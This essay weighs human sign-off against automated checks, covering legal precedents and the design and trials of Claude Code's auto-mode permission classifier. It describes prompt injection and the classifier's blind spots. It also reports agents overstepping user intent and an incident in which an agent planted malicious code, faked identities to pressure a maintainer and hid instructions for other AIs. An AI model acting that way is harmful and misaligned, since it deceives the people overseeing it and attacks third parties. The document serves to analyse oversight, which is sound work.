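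It is also hard to enforce. In 1938 the U.S. Supreme Court declared the Kansas City order void for lack of a full hearing, mainly because the agencies had never had a fair chance to answer the department's case against them. The Secretary made a new order, and the agencies' lawyers questioned him in court about how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. The printed record alone ran to 1,340 pages. In 1941 the Court ruled that he should never have had to answer. Nobody may cross-examine a judge about how carefully they read the file, and the justices thought the Secretary deserved the same respect. Later cases make an exception where there is strong evidence of bad faith. Otherwise, the losing side can seldom find out whether the official met the duty to consider the evidence.

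### The director who approves the accounts

Company directors are a useful comparison because they depend heavily on other people's work. Centro, an Australian owner of shopping centres, published accounts for 2007 that classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The accounts also left out guarantees of about US$1.75 billion that the group had given after the financial year ended. The accounts of its retail trust showed no short-term debt, when the true figure was A$598 million. Accounting staff and outside auditors had missed the errors, and the board approved the accounts on 6 September 2007.

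In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey*, the corporate regulator took seven directors and the chief financial officer to court. Middleton (2011) held that every director had broken the law, while describing them as intelligent, experienced and conscientious. The directors had argued that they relied on management and auditors, and nobody suggested that they had any reason to distrust either.

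Middleton distinguished preparing the accounts from approving them. Directors may leave the bookkeeping and the daily running of the business to others, take specialist advice, and not know the finer points of accounting standards. But the Corporations Act gives the board and each director the specific task of approving the financial statements, and they can't rely solely on others for that, "no matter how competent or trustworthy they may appear to be". Each director must read the statements, understand them, and ask whether they fit with what he already knows about the company. The directors' lawyers warned that this duty would empty Australia's boardrooms overnight. Middleton noted that directors are generally well paid and thought capable people would still want the job.

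Approval is more than a formality because directors compare the accounts with what they know. The Centro directors knew about the debts and guarantees, or should have known, and could have noticed that they were missing. A tool with access to the loan agreements might have flagged the omissions sooner. The judgment would not stop a director from using such a tool to decide what to ask management about, but a clean result from it would have the same standing as one from the auditors, and the director would still have to read the accounts.

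An experienced auditor called by the non-executive directors testified that it would be "rare indeed" for people in their position to spot a failure to follow accounting policies. But Middleton found that anyone who focused on these omissions could easily see them. Both may be right, since a board that reads its accounts quickly will rarely spot even obvious omissions. If the auditor was right about boards in general, though, the law imposes on every board a duty that only occasionally leads it to find an error.

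The consequences were mild. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey (No 2)*, Middleton (2011) refused to excuse the six non-executive directors and formally declared that they had broken the law, but he neither fined them nor imposed the bans the regulator had wanted. He accepted that the safeguards they relied on had failed through no fault of their own, and he thought the declarations and the damage to their reputations would deter others.

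### Laws that name a human

The courts inferred most of these duties from older rules about signatures, hearings and accounts. Newer laws on automated decisions explicitly mention a human. EU data protection law has tests for whether a person was really involved in a decision, but several other measures go further and specify who has to act.

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act is probably the strictest. It covers remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone. EU or national law can also lift the two-person requirement for law enforcement,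 migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate there. Since those are the fields where governments most want to use the technology, the exception could remove much of the protection. The Act's preamble adds that the person operating the system can be one of the two, and that an automatic entry in the system's log may be enough to record their checks.

For other high-risk systems, the AI Act is less exact about what people must do. Article 14 requires the provider, which develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26(2) requires the deployer, which uses it, to assign oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support they need. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that a deployer could meet these duties by writing detailed instructions for an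 agent in advance, setting conditions under which it must hand over to a person, and inspecting its work afterwards. On that reading, the Act still requires the overseer to be a natural person, but an AI reviewer can do much of the monitoring, and no person has to approve each action.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, by contrast, reserves certain decisions about people who get their work through an app, such as couriers and drivers, for humans. Under Article 10(5), a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that harms the worker as badly. The platform's software can still flag a courier and collect the evidence. The courier is entitled to written reasons and to a contact person with the authority to discuss the decision. The courier can also ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks.

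Under California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, software used by health insurers may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, can do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and their individual circumstances. The prohibition does not stop insurers from using software to speed up approvals.

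Fewer of these rules bind anyone today than their dates of enactment suggest:

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, including the two-person rule | Not yet applicable; start date for most high-risk systems is 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 5(3), on live facial recognition by police | Applicable since 2 February 2025 |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December 2026 |
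| California SB 1120 | In force since 1 January 2025 |

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them, and delayed them longer for AI built into certain regulated products. Until the duties start, European law does not require two people to confirm an ordinary biometric match. Article 5(3), a smaller safeguard, bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on a live facial recognition match. A directive binds governments and not companies, so a courier in a country that missed this week's deadline generally can't enforce the new rule against a private platform yet.

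### Answering for a decision

These laws do not explain why a person matters so much. Insured patients might care more about having fewer wrongful refusals than about having a licensed professional decide. The best philosophical account of what they would lose without that professional relies on answerability, which Baum and colleagues define as an obligation to explain and justify what happened. They distinguish it from blameworthiness, or being a fitting target for blame or resentment, so someone can be answerable without having done anything wrong.

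In their example, the head of a research group has an AI agent handle her correspondence. The agent declines meetings that clash with older commitments, and each refusal looks sensible. Over a week, however, it turns away mostly students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. A student who has lost out may demand an explanation. The professor might justify the pattern by showing that the other commitments were more urgent. She might admit that her instructions should have treated students differently but offer an excuse, for instance that she could not reasonably have foreseen the gap. She might also reply that her role did not require her to prevent the harm, or that the agent did not cause it. If none of these is true, she owes an apology. Blame is appropriate only if the justifications and excuses have failed.

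The student is entitled to ask the professor for an answer because of her role as a supervisor, even if no engineer can reconstruct why the agent turned the student away. Baum and colleagues also treat answerability as strict, meaning that the professor owes an answer even when her instructions were faultless and nobody could have foreseen the harm. The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected that people can answer for something only if they had a chance to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues reply that the professor had that chance earlier, when she could take precautions against that type of harm.

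This explains why it matters to have a person who must answer, but it doesn't show that the person must approve each decision. Baum and colleagues think most of what agents do doesn't need such approval. Reviewing every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so the professor discharges her responsibility through her instructions, escalation rules and inspections. People who favour delegation could accept nearly all of this. The account is also of limited use to companies because it concerns a single person supervising agents. Baum and colleagues say it needs further work before it covers institutions or several people who share the oversight.

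Defenders of personal approval must also assume that some people are entitled to an answer about their own case. Suppose a platform closes a courier's account for fraud, and the courier asks why. A manager who only supervises the system can say that it is right 97 percent of the time and the company tested it carefully. That may be true, and it is a good reason to use the system, but it doesn't explain the decision about this courier. A manager who read the file can say that the same phone was logged in at two addresses on 14 March, and can listen when the courier explains that a brother had borrowed it.

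An AI system could give the same reason about the phone and could also reconsider. So the premise has to be that the courier is owed a decision by someone who had the power to decide otherwise and who can be held to their reasons by a superior, a court or the courier's next question. This is more plausible when someone loses a livelihood than when they lose a dispute over a $7,200 refund. It is also a moral claim, so measuring accuracy cannot confirm or refute it, and a person who cares only about getting the right result can consistently reject it.

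### If the human adds only a name

Critics reply that this overestimates actual human approvers. If the manager at the platform agrees with the software every time, the human step adds no accuracy and only provides someone to blame. Fink calls such a person a "liability sponge", and Elish describes operators in the same position. The paperwork of oversight can also make a decision look more controlled than it is, a danger that Baum and colleagues acknowledge in their own proposal.

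An hour of phone calls would have stopped the lawsuit against Chromatic, and a careful reading would have exposed Centro's missing debts. In both cases, the human check added nothing because nobody did it. But these cases are poor evidence of how much human judgment usually contributes, because lawsuits arise when somebody failed to look and looking would have helped. Careful readings that found nothing, or that missed the error anyway, don't lead to lawsuits.

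Human approval can also protect people without improving overall accuracy, if the law requires it at the right point. Suppose an insurer's software examines 1,000 requests, 900 of which the insurer should cover, and wrongly marks 45 of those 900 for refusal. Under a rule like California's, a refusal goes out only if a physician agrees. With the software unchanged, she can't increase the number of wrongful refusals, and if she overturns 15 of the 45, only 30 patients are wrongly refused. She will probably also approve a few treatments that the insurer had good grounds to refuse, so she might make as many errors in total as the software, but fewer of them will harm the patients the legislature wanted to protect. The two-person rule for biometric matches works similarly. The benefit vanishes if she agrees with every refusal, and it shrinks if the insurer sets its software to refuse more readily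 because it expects her to catch the mistakes.

The critics are right when the approver has no time, no information or no real power to refuse, and a consistent defender of personal judgment should agree with them. Such a person has not made the decision in the sense that Hughes or Middleton required, so the organisation has not met the requirement. That is why the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive demand that the person have competence, training and authority, although neither sets a minimum time per decision.

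Taking the requirement seriously is expensive. The finance manager cannot exercise judgment on 200 refunds in a day, so her company would have to appoint more managers or openly raise the $5,000 threshold. An insurer would need enough physicians to review refusals, and a platform would need someone awake at three in the morning to suspend a stolen courier account. Some of this slowness is deliberate, since an organisation that must find a person for each refusal has a reason to refuse less often. But the delay also exposes customers to the thief using the stolen account, and patients would be harmed if the physicians turned out to make many more mistakes than the software they were supposed to correct.

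## The case for letting the more accurate checker decide

People who put catching errors first think approvals exist to stop harm, so whichever checker stops more harm should decide, whether it is a manager, a script or an AI reviewer. For example, they would let software refuse treatment if it made fewer mistakes than physicians.

Much of the argument's force comes from who bears the harm. If one checker stops 89 of every 100 harmful actions and another stops 14, a company that chooses the second because it is human lets 75 more through. The harm often falls on customers or strangers who had no say in the choice, and someone who has lost their medical records gains little from knowing that a person approved the action.

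The law partly supports this view. Lord Macmillan's 1938 ruling required an owner without technical skill to leave workplace safety to someone with that skill. Most cases that demand personal judgment come from a time when the only alternative to the named person was another person, who was probably about as careful. The judges in *Adams* and *Morgan* did not have to choose between an official and a machine that made an eighth as many mistakes.

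The view doesn't favour machines as such. Where people catch more, people should decide, and where nobody has measured either checker, it gives no answer. It also has to count false alarms, because a checker that blocks everything catches every harmful action. One way to compare two checkers is by their expected loss per action:

p × m × H + (1 − p) × f × D

Here p is the share of actions that are harmful, m is the share of harmful actions that the checker misses, and H is the damage from each miss. The share of harmless actions that the checker blocks is f, and D is the cost of blocking one. Suppose four of the refund company's 200 daily requests are bad, and approving one costs the company $7,000. The company would lose about $24,000 a day with a checker that misses 86 percent of bad requests, and about $3,100 with one that misses 11 percent. If blocking a good request costs $200 in staff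 time and goodwill, the second checker would have to block more than 105 of the 196 good requests before the first became the better choice, even if the first blocked none.

A milder version of this view has wide support. Contributors from AI companies, governments and universities produced ten principles for managing AI agents, following a scientific meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026. The principle on human oversight is based on the premise that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long and complex tasks. It calls for people to decide at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. It lists AI-assisted oversight as one acceptable method, alongside approval checkpoints, live monitoring and review in batches. An organisation may relax its approval requirements as an agent shows that it is reliable. But that judgment is about the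 agent's record, and it doesn't imply that an AI reviewer should replace the approver whenever the reviewer is more accurate.

### How auto mode replaces the prompt

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, is probably the best-documented case of an AI reviewer taking over approvals from people. It originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file, and some users found this so tiresome that they switched the checks off. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an option between manual approval and no checks, which the company still advised people to use in isolated environments. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, except those configured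 for HIPAA, a US law on health data, which still started with manual approval.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the original design. With later changes, it works in this order:

1. Fixed rules release actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files. They also release actions that the user's own narrow standing rules allow, but auto mode sets aside rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
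2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead too, because a person can review them later using version control, software that keeps earlier copies.
3. Most other actions, including system commands and web requests, go to a classifier, here a language model that either allows or blocks an action. Its first pass gives a one-word answer and errs towards blocking.
4. If the first pass flags the action, the model reconsiders it with written reasoning. It compares the action with more than 20 rules about what to block, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for.
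5. If the second pass also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. Some actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside site, are hard denials. The classifier is designed never to approve them, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running without a user to ask, it shuts down.

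The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. Leaving out the explanations stops the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and leaving out the contents protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious. Because of these omissions, the classifier lacks some relevant facts. For example, if the agent cancels a job with a certain number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the number or invented it.

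The classifier has to judge whether the user authorised an action as well as how dangerous it is. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project, and it began deleting copies on a shared server. Auto mode should block this because the request was vague and the deletion permanent. But in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger and wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. The classifier has to infer consent from what the user said earlier, whereas users who approve actions themselves have at least been asked, even if they click without reading.

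### One dangerous command for each tester

The main evidence for auto mode comes from a trial reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for what it told them was a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

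Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0 percent. Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two caught the command, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

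A cautious company might require both the person and the classifier to approve each action. In this trial, that would have caught 943 commands and raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. People would have added one catch for about every 176 dangerous commands. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, they would have to answer about 175,000 prompts for each extra catch, which would take more than 240 hours at five seconds each.

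People caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, fewer than the roughly 16 expected if they had been equally likely to notice any command. They seem to have done worst on the same commands as the classifier. Perhaps those commands looked harmless to anyone who read only the text, but if the study used just a few different commands, one or two odd ones could have produced the pattern.

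Testers also got worse over a session. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because even testers who had answered few prompts approved about five of every six dangerous commands.

### How much the trial proves

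Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result, since it sells Claude Code and reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer and blogger Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he also points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through, and he asks for more independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection. He would rather run agents without access to anything that could do serious harm.

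The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. A developer who might lose a week's work would probably read more closely. But the testers also knew that someone was watching, which tends to make people more careful. The trial can't show which effect was larger, though they seem unlikely to account for most of a gap of 75 percentage points.

A more serious limitation is that the trial compared auto mode with how people typically approve actions, not with careful review. Anthropic had earlier collected 52 real cases in which Claude Code went further than its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17 percent of them. The company called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend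 on. That advice fits the accuracy view if a careful person reviewing a few important changes catches more than the classifier, which the trial didn't test.

The trial also did not count false alarms. An earlier test counted them, using 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff. The first pass wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, while the full process wrongly blocked only 0.4 percent. But on the 52 real cases, the second pass raised the share of misses from 6.6 to 17 percent. In effect, Anthropic accepted some extra danger in return for far fewer interruptions, and other companies might reasonably choose differently.

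Data from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign of reflexive clicking, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent if only 3 percent of the commands were bad. Anthropic's users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Some of them presumably just want a different approach and see no danger in the plan, but this still suggests that people pay attention when the decision is about something they understand and care about.

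Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent of sessions in auto mode.

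These rates are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 in manual mode and 300 in auto mode. At the reported rates, about six manual sessions and seven auto sessions would be seriously harmful, so auto mode would be no safer. Users also choose their mode, and those doing risky work may prefer to approve actions themselves. Many users of manual mode had standing rules that skipped some prompts, so they may never have been asked about some of the harmful actions. The grader was also a model, and harm that neither it nor the classifier can recognise would not appear in the figures.

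Tests with simulated attacks add a little evidence. The safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 percent succeeded with the permission checks switched off, so the models themselves had resisted nearly all of them. The same evaluation gives better evidence for AI reviewers in its results for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, where automated review cut the attack success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 percent.

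AI monitors, including auto mode, also miss misconduct. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested auto mode independently of Anthropic on deliberately ambiguous tasks, and auto mode let harmful actions through there too.

### Whether the prompts are to blame

Mitchell and colleagues would probably see the testers' 13.6 percent as evidence against the prompts rather than against people. They argue that developers design agents around the agent's needs and leave users to police the software while doing their own work. Requests arrive quickly and often lack context, so people fall back on fast, habitual thinking. Over time they also get less practice at the underlying work and get worse at spotting mistakes in it. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to write summaries that are easy to approve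 without scrutiny.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a similar decline "oversight saturation" and notes that it can continue for a long time before any particular failure reveals it. Reviewers may not notice the decline either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7 percent of surveyed software practitioners believed that they read permission requests carefully. Anthropic's testers were different people, but their results give some reason to doubt such beliefs.

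There is better evidence that conditions matter. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 faults that passed all the visible checks, or 39 percent. Beginners fixed 17 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on those where they failed. Their confidence was no guide, since they rated it four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault.

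The 39 percent shows that time and skill are associated with better checking. It doesn't show that better prompts would triple the testers' score, because finding a subtle bug is a different task from refusing a dangerous command. Seeing the agent fail may also improve checking, but only briefly. Participants who had just seen a visible failure caught half of the hidden faults in the next task. When there was one flawless task in between, they caught one of 11, although that comparison included few people.

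If attention runs out, asking for more approvals can make things worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with a reviewer who is perfect for the first C requests and then declines. The reviewer's reliability after n requests is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With C set at 25, the reviewer catches 60 percent of dangerous actions by the 45th request and 20 percent from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 coding actions, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64 percent of actions reduced that to 42 percent. An attacker could exploit the decline by hiding one malicious request among many harmless ones. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire in this way, so it can't prove that they do. If anything, it makes the reviewer too accurate,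 since the simulated reviewer catches 100 percent of dangerous actions near the start and Anthropic's testers caught about 17 percent.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest remedies such as having reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, examine related actions in one batch, take enforced breaks, and rotate between tasks. An employer could also plant known errors, called canaries, and give reviewers who miss one a rest or more training. Anthropic's swapped command was in effect a single canary for each tester. Mitchell and colleagues admit that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that slow them down. Their proposals draw on research into automation and human attention, but they haven't shown how much these measures would raise the catch rate for permission prompts.

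The potential gain is large. If better-designed reviews let people catch half of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, requiring both checks would stop 94.5 percent instead of 89.6. But people would need to improve more than sixfold to match the classifier on their own, and nobody has time to carefully review hundreds of prompts a day. The sensible conclusion from Mitchell and colleagues' argument is to ask people for fewer approvals and prepare them much better for each one. An AI reviewer could handle the rest.

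It also exposes a weakness in auto mode's fallback, which returns control to the user after repeated blocks. By then the user may not have looked closely at a command for weeks, and the agent is behaving at its strangest. That user has had less practice than someone who approved every command by hand, though perhaps also less chance to develop the habit of approving without reading.

### Mistakes that reviewer and agent share

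An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but it can fail in other ways. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine running on the same model, with one agent acting as project manager and eight as programmers. One task was to build a program that decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so each had to fall short on safety or go over budget.

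Teams of agents sacrificed far more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by a single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem for someone else in the group. Agents in teams less often tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, or tried to fix it. In a statistical analysis across models, these three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the single agent's advantage. They accounted for less of it on a second task, recommending news articles, where Mythos Preview's teams did only three points worse.

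Adding approval steps didn't reliably help. In some versions of the study, no programmer could finish a piece of work until another agent approved it, and some reviewers had explicit instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The best results came from putting one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. An organisation that only adds an AI approver to a team of AI agents therefore shouldn't assume the team is safer. The study tested only Claude models, so other models may behave differently, and it relied on another Claude model to classify the agents' behaviour.

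Auto mode avoids part of this problem because its classifier has a single job and the power to block. But the classifier evaluates one action at a time, and the teams failed because nobody took charge of the work as a whole. An AI reviewer at the refund company might approve 190 refunds that each look fine without detecting that one person had claimed 12 of them under different names.

A reviewer may also share the agent's misconceptions. When auto mode launched, its classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models that could also serve as the agent. If the agent mistakes a shared database for a test copy, a classifier built on the same model may well do the same. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) warns that language models can also favour outputs like their own when they act as evaluators. Giving the classifier different information and a different task should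 reduce the overlap, but may not eliminate it.

Anthropic's trial can't settle this, because the researchers planted the dangerous commands and Claude had not chosen them. The 52 real cases are more relevant because the agent overstepped on its own. The classifier missed 17 percent of those, compared with 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Shared blind spots between the two models could explain the difference, but the real cases may also have been harder. They came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude any harm that nobody noticed.

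Some blind spots come from missing information and affect any checker. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because they were exactly what the user had requested. One ran a publishing tool that also overwrote the project's source code. The other updated a database and deleted three of its tables. A person reading either command would probably have approved it too. But a reviewer with a short report of what the command did in an isolated copy had enough evidence to block it. The median approval took 3.2 seconds. For commands like these, giving the checker better information may matter more than choosing between a person and a machine.

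### The change that a person refused

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for the government, ran a hacking exercise 122 times. It gave the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the change, but the maintainer refused.

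The maintainer had help from Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Demir had warned that the change would install malware, and that the agent then used a fake account to try to discredit him. No rule made Demir responsible for checking the code, so his warning was almost the opposite of the diffusion of responsibility in the agent teams.

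This is an example of human approval stopping an AI agent, which a trial average of 13.6 percent might make seem improbable. But a single case can't show how often maintainers unknowingly approve malicious changes. AISI described the margin in several of the cases as narrow, "resting on human vigilance" where a more capable agent would call for a reliable technical barrier. An automated alert about unusual network traffic led AISI's staff to discover the agent's activity.

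An AI reviewer would not obviously have done worse than the maintainer, but the agent had also planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. Auto mode's classifier is partly protected from such instructions because it never receives the contents of files. A reviewer that checks whether code is malicious has to read the code, so it can't have that protection. A person who catches fewer problems overall may still be a useful second check here, because an attack that fools the model may not fool them.

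The refund company could test which checker is better by planting false claims among the day's 200 requests, without telling the manager or the AI reviewer which ones, and recording which of them each catches and how many honest customers each turns away. The result may differ by type of claim. The AI reviewer will probably be better at finding duplicates, while the manager may do better with a customer whose story doesn't fit what the warehouse staff remember. The test would cover only the kinds of fraud the company had thought to plant, and the company would have to repeat it whenever the reviewer's model changed.

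## When a signature applied by a machine or another person counts

If the AI reviewer won that test, the company might let it decide the large refunds but still enter the manager's name beside each one, because the policy requires a finance manager's approval. Judges have ruled for centuries on names applied by clerks, stamps and machines, and have mostly accepted them. But disputes about signatures conflate who made the mark, who authorised it and who made the decision it records. Usually one person did all three, so nobody has to separate these questions. When a script enters the name, they need separate answers, because the manager may have authorised the use of her name without considering the refund.

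### A solicitor's rubber stamp

In 1952 the solicitor Charles Goodman billed a company, J Eban Ltd, about £50. The covering letter had a rubber-stamped copy of his firm's name in his handwriting instead of a handwritten signature. The company objected to the bill, arguing among other things that a solicitor had to sign it and Goodman hadn't. According to Estates Gazette's *Do electronic signatures work?*, only one of the three Court of Appeal judges accepted this argument.

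The majority held that the stamp was a signature. The case summary *Goodman v Eban (J) Ltd* records that Sir Raymond Evershed, the senior judge, considered it essential to put one's name on the document, with a pen or otherwise, so as "to personally authenticate" it. But he called signing by rubber stamp "undesirable", and would probably have insisted on handwriting if there had been no earlier decisions to follow.

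Lord Justice Denning dissented, mainly arguing that no two people write alike, so a handwritten signature guarantees that the signer "has given his personal attention to the document" (quoted in Lamont, 2019, *No more waiting for the ink to dry*). Anyone in an office can use a stamp, he argued, and the recipient can't know who did. He added that people use the phrase "rubber stamp" with contempt, as the opposite of a sensible person's "reasoned attention".

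Denning was right that a stamp is poor evidence of who used it. According to *The Signature in Law*, eighteenth-century judges stopped accepting wax seals as signatures for much the same reason, since anybody could apply a seal and many looked alike. Denning was less convincing that signing by hand shows attention to the document. Handwriting helps to prove who signed, but people sign documents by hand every day without reading them.

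A year later, in the Court of Appeal's *London County Council v Agricultural Food Products Ltd* (1955), Denning himself accepted a signature that its owner had not written. The council wanted two plots for a new road, and the leases let it end the tenancies with a notice "signed by the Valuer to the Council". The tenants saw that the valuer's name, J. E. J. Toole, was in different handwriting on the two notices. An assistant valuer had written it each time. Denning held that the signature was valid if Toole had authorised it, because the lease named an office and the tenants might not have known who held it. He thought the assistant should have added "p.p.", the usual mark of someone signing for another, and called the omission misleading, but older cases stopped him from invalidating the notices because of it.

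The refund policy also names an office, so a deputy could probably write the manager's name with her permission. But the London case doesn't establish that a deputy may decide whether to pay, because it was about the mark and its authorisation. The tenants never disputed that the council had decided to end their leases.

A stamp with only a company's name on it is weaker still. In *Lazarus Estates Ltd v Beasley*, a landlord had stamped its name on a notice raising a tenant's rent. The judge said the court was not approving the practice, and noted that nothing showed who had affixed the stamp. An approval log that records only "admin" likewise doesn't show who gave the approval.

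### The chef and the signing machine

In *Ramsay v Love* (2015), the chef Gordon Ramsay asked the High Court to rule that a personal guarantee did not bind him because a machine had signed it. In February 2008 one of his companies took a 25-year lease of a London building for a restaurant and small hotel, at £640,000 a year. The lease included the guarantee, with what looked like Ramsay's signature, written by the machine with a real pen. Using the machine required a number code and a card that held the signature. Ramsay's father-in-law, Christopher Hutcheson, who ran the business, had either operated it or told someone else to. Ramsay went to court after the restaurant lost a lot of money and the two men fell out.

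Ramsay's lawyers accepted that he did not have to hold the pen, and that the signature would have been his if he had operated the machine himself or had expressly authorised someone else to use it on that document. Nobody raised the rule that a witness must be present when a person signs a deed. The main remaining issue was whether Hutcheson had authority to commit Ramsay to the guarantee.

Mr Justice Morgan rejected Ramsay's claim that he had not known the machine signed legal documents. Hutcheson's office had used the machine on dozens of them, including publishing contracts, bank guarantees and annual reports, and Ramsay would very likely have noticed that he was signing far fewer by hand. But the judge found it unproven that Ramsay knew about this guarantee. Hutcheson made such decisions without asking Ramsay, who knew he was not hearing the details.

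Ramsay lost anyway. When the two men went into business together, he had told Hutcheson, "I don't have a strong business acumen: look after me," and he never limited which business contracts Hutcheson could make for him. He also testified that he had told Hutcheson he would give a personal guarantee if the business couldn't support a lease by itself. The judge held that Hutcheson's general authority covered the guarantee, so Ramsay was bound whether or not he knew about it.

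The machine made the mark, Ramsay had authorised its use in general terms, and Hutcheson took the decision. The court could enforce the result because Ramsay was free to let somebody else decide how to risk his own money. An approver whose power comes from a statute or an employer may not have that freedom.

The evidence also counts against Denning's faith in handwriting. Ramsay's wife testified that she signed documents for her father, Hutcheson, by hand without reading them, because she trusted him completely. The judge thought it likely that Ramsay would have relied on Hutcheson in the same way if he had been given the papers, so signing by hand would probably not have made him pay them any more attention.

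### What a president can hand over

The US Constitution says that if the president approves a bill, "he shall sign it". In 2005 the White House asked the Justice Department whether the president could sign a bill by telling a subordinate to apply his signature, for example with an autopen, a machine like Ramsay's. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005) concluded that he could. Its lawyers were considering a president who is away from Washington when a bill has to take effect at once, perhaps to prevent a government shutdown. Barack Obama used an autopen this way in 2011, when he was in France and parts of the Patriot Act were about to expire.

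The opinion relies on old English and American cases. In one from 1632, the officers of a royal forest had all agreed to a document with a single seal, and it bound them all. The Justice Department's lawyers inferred that the person who affirms a document need not be the person who marks it. Many courts required agents to sign deeds in the principal's name, because a deed in the agent's own name was void, so a name written by someone else was often the correct form.

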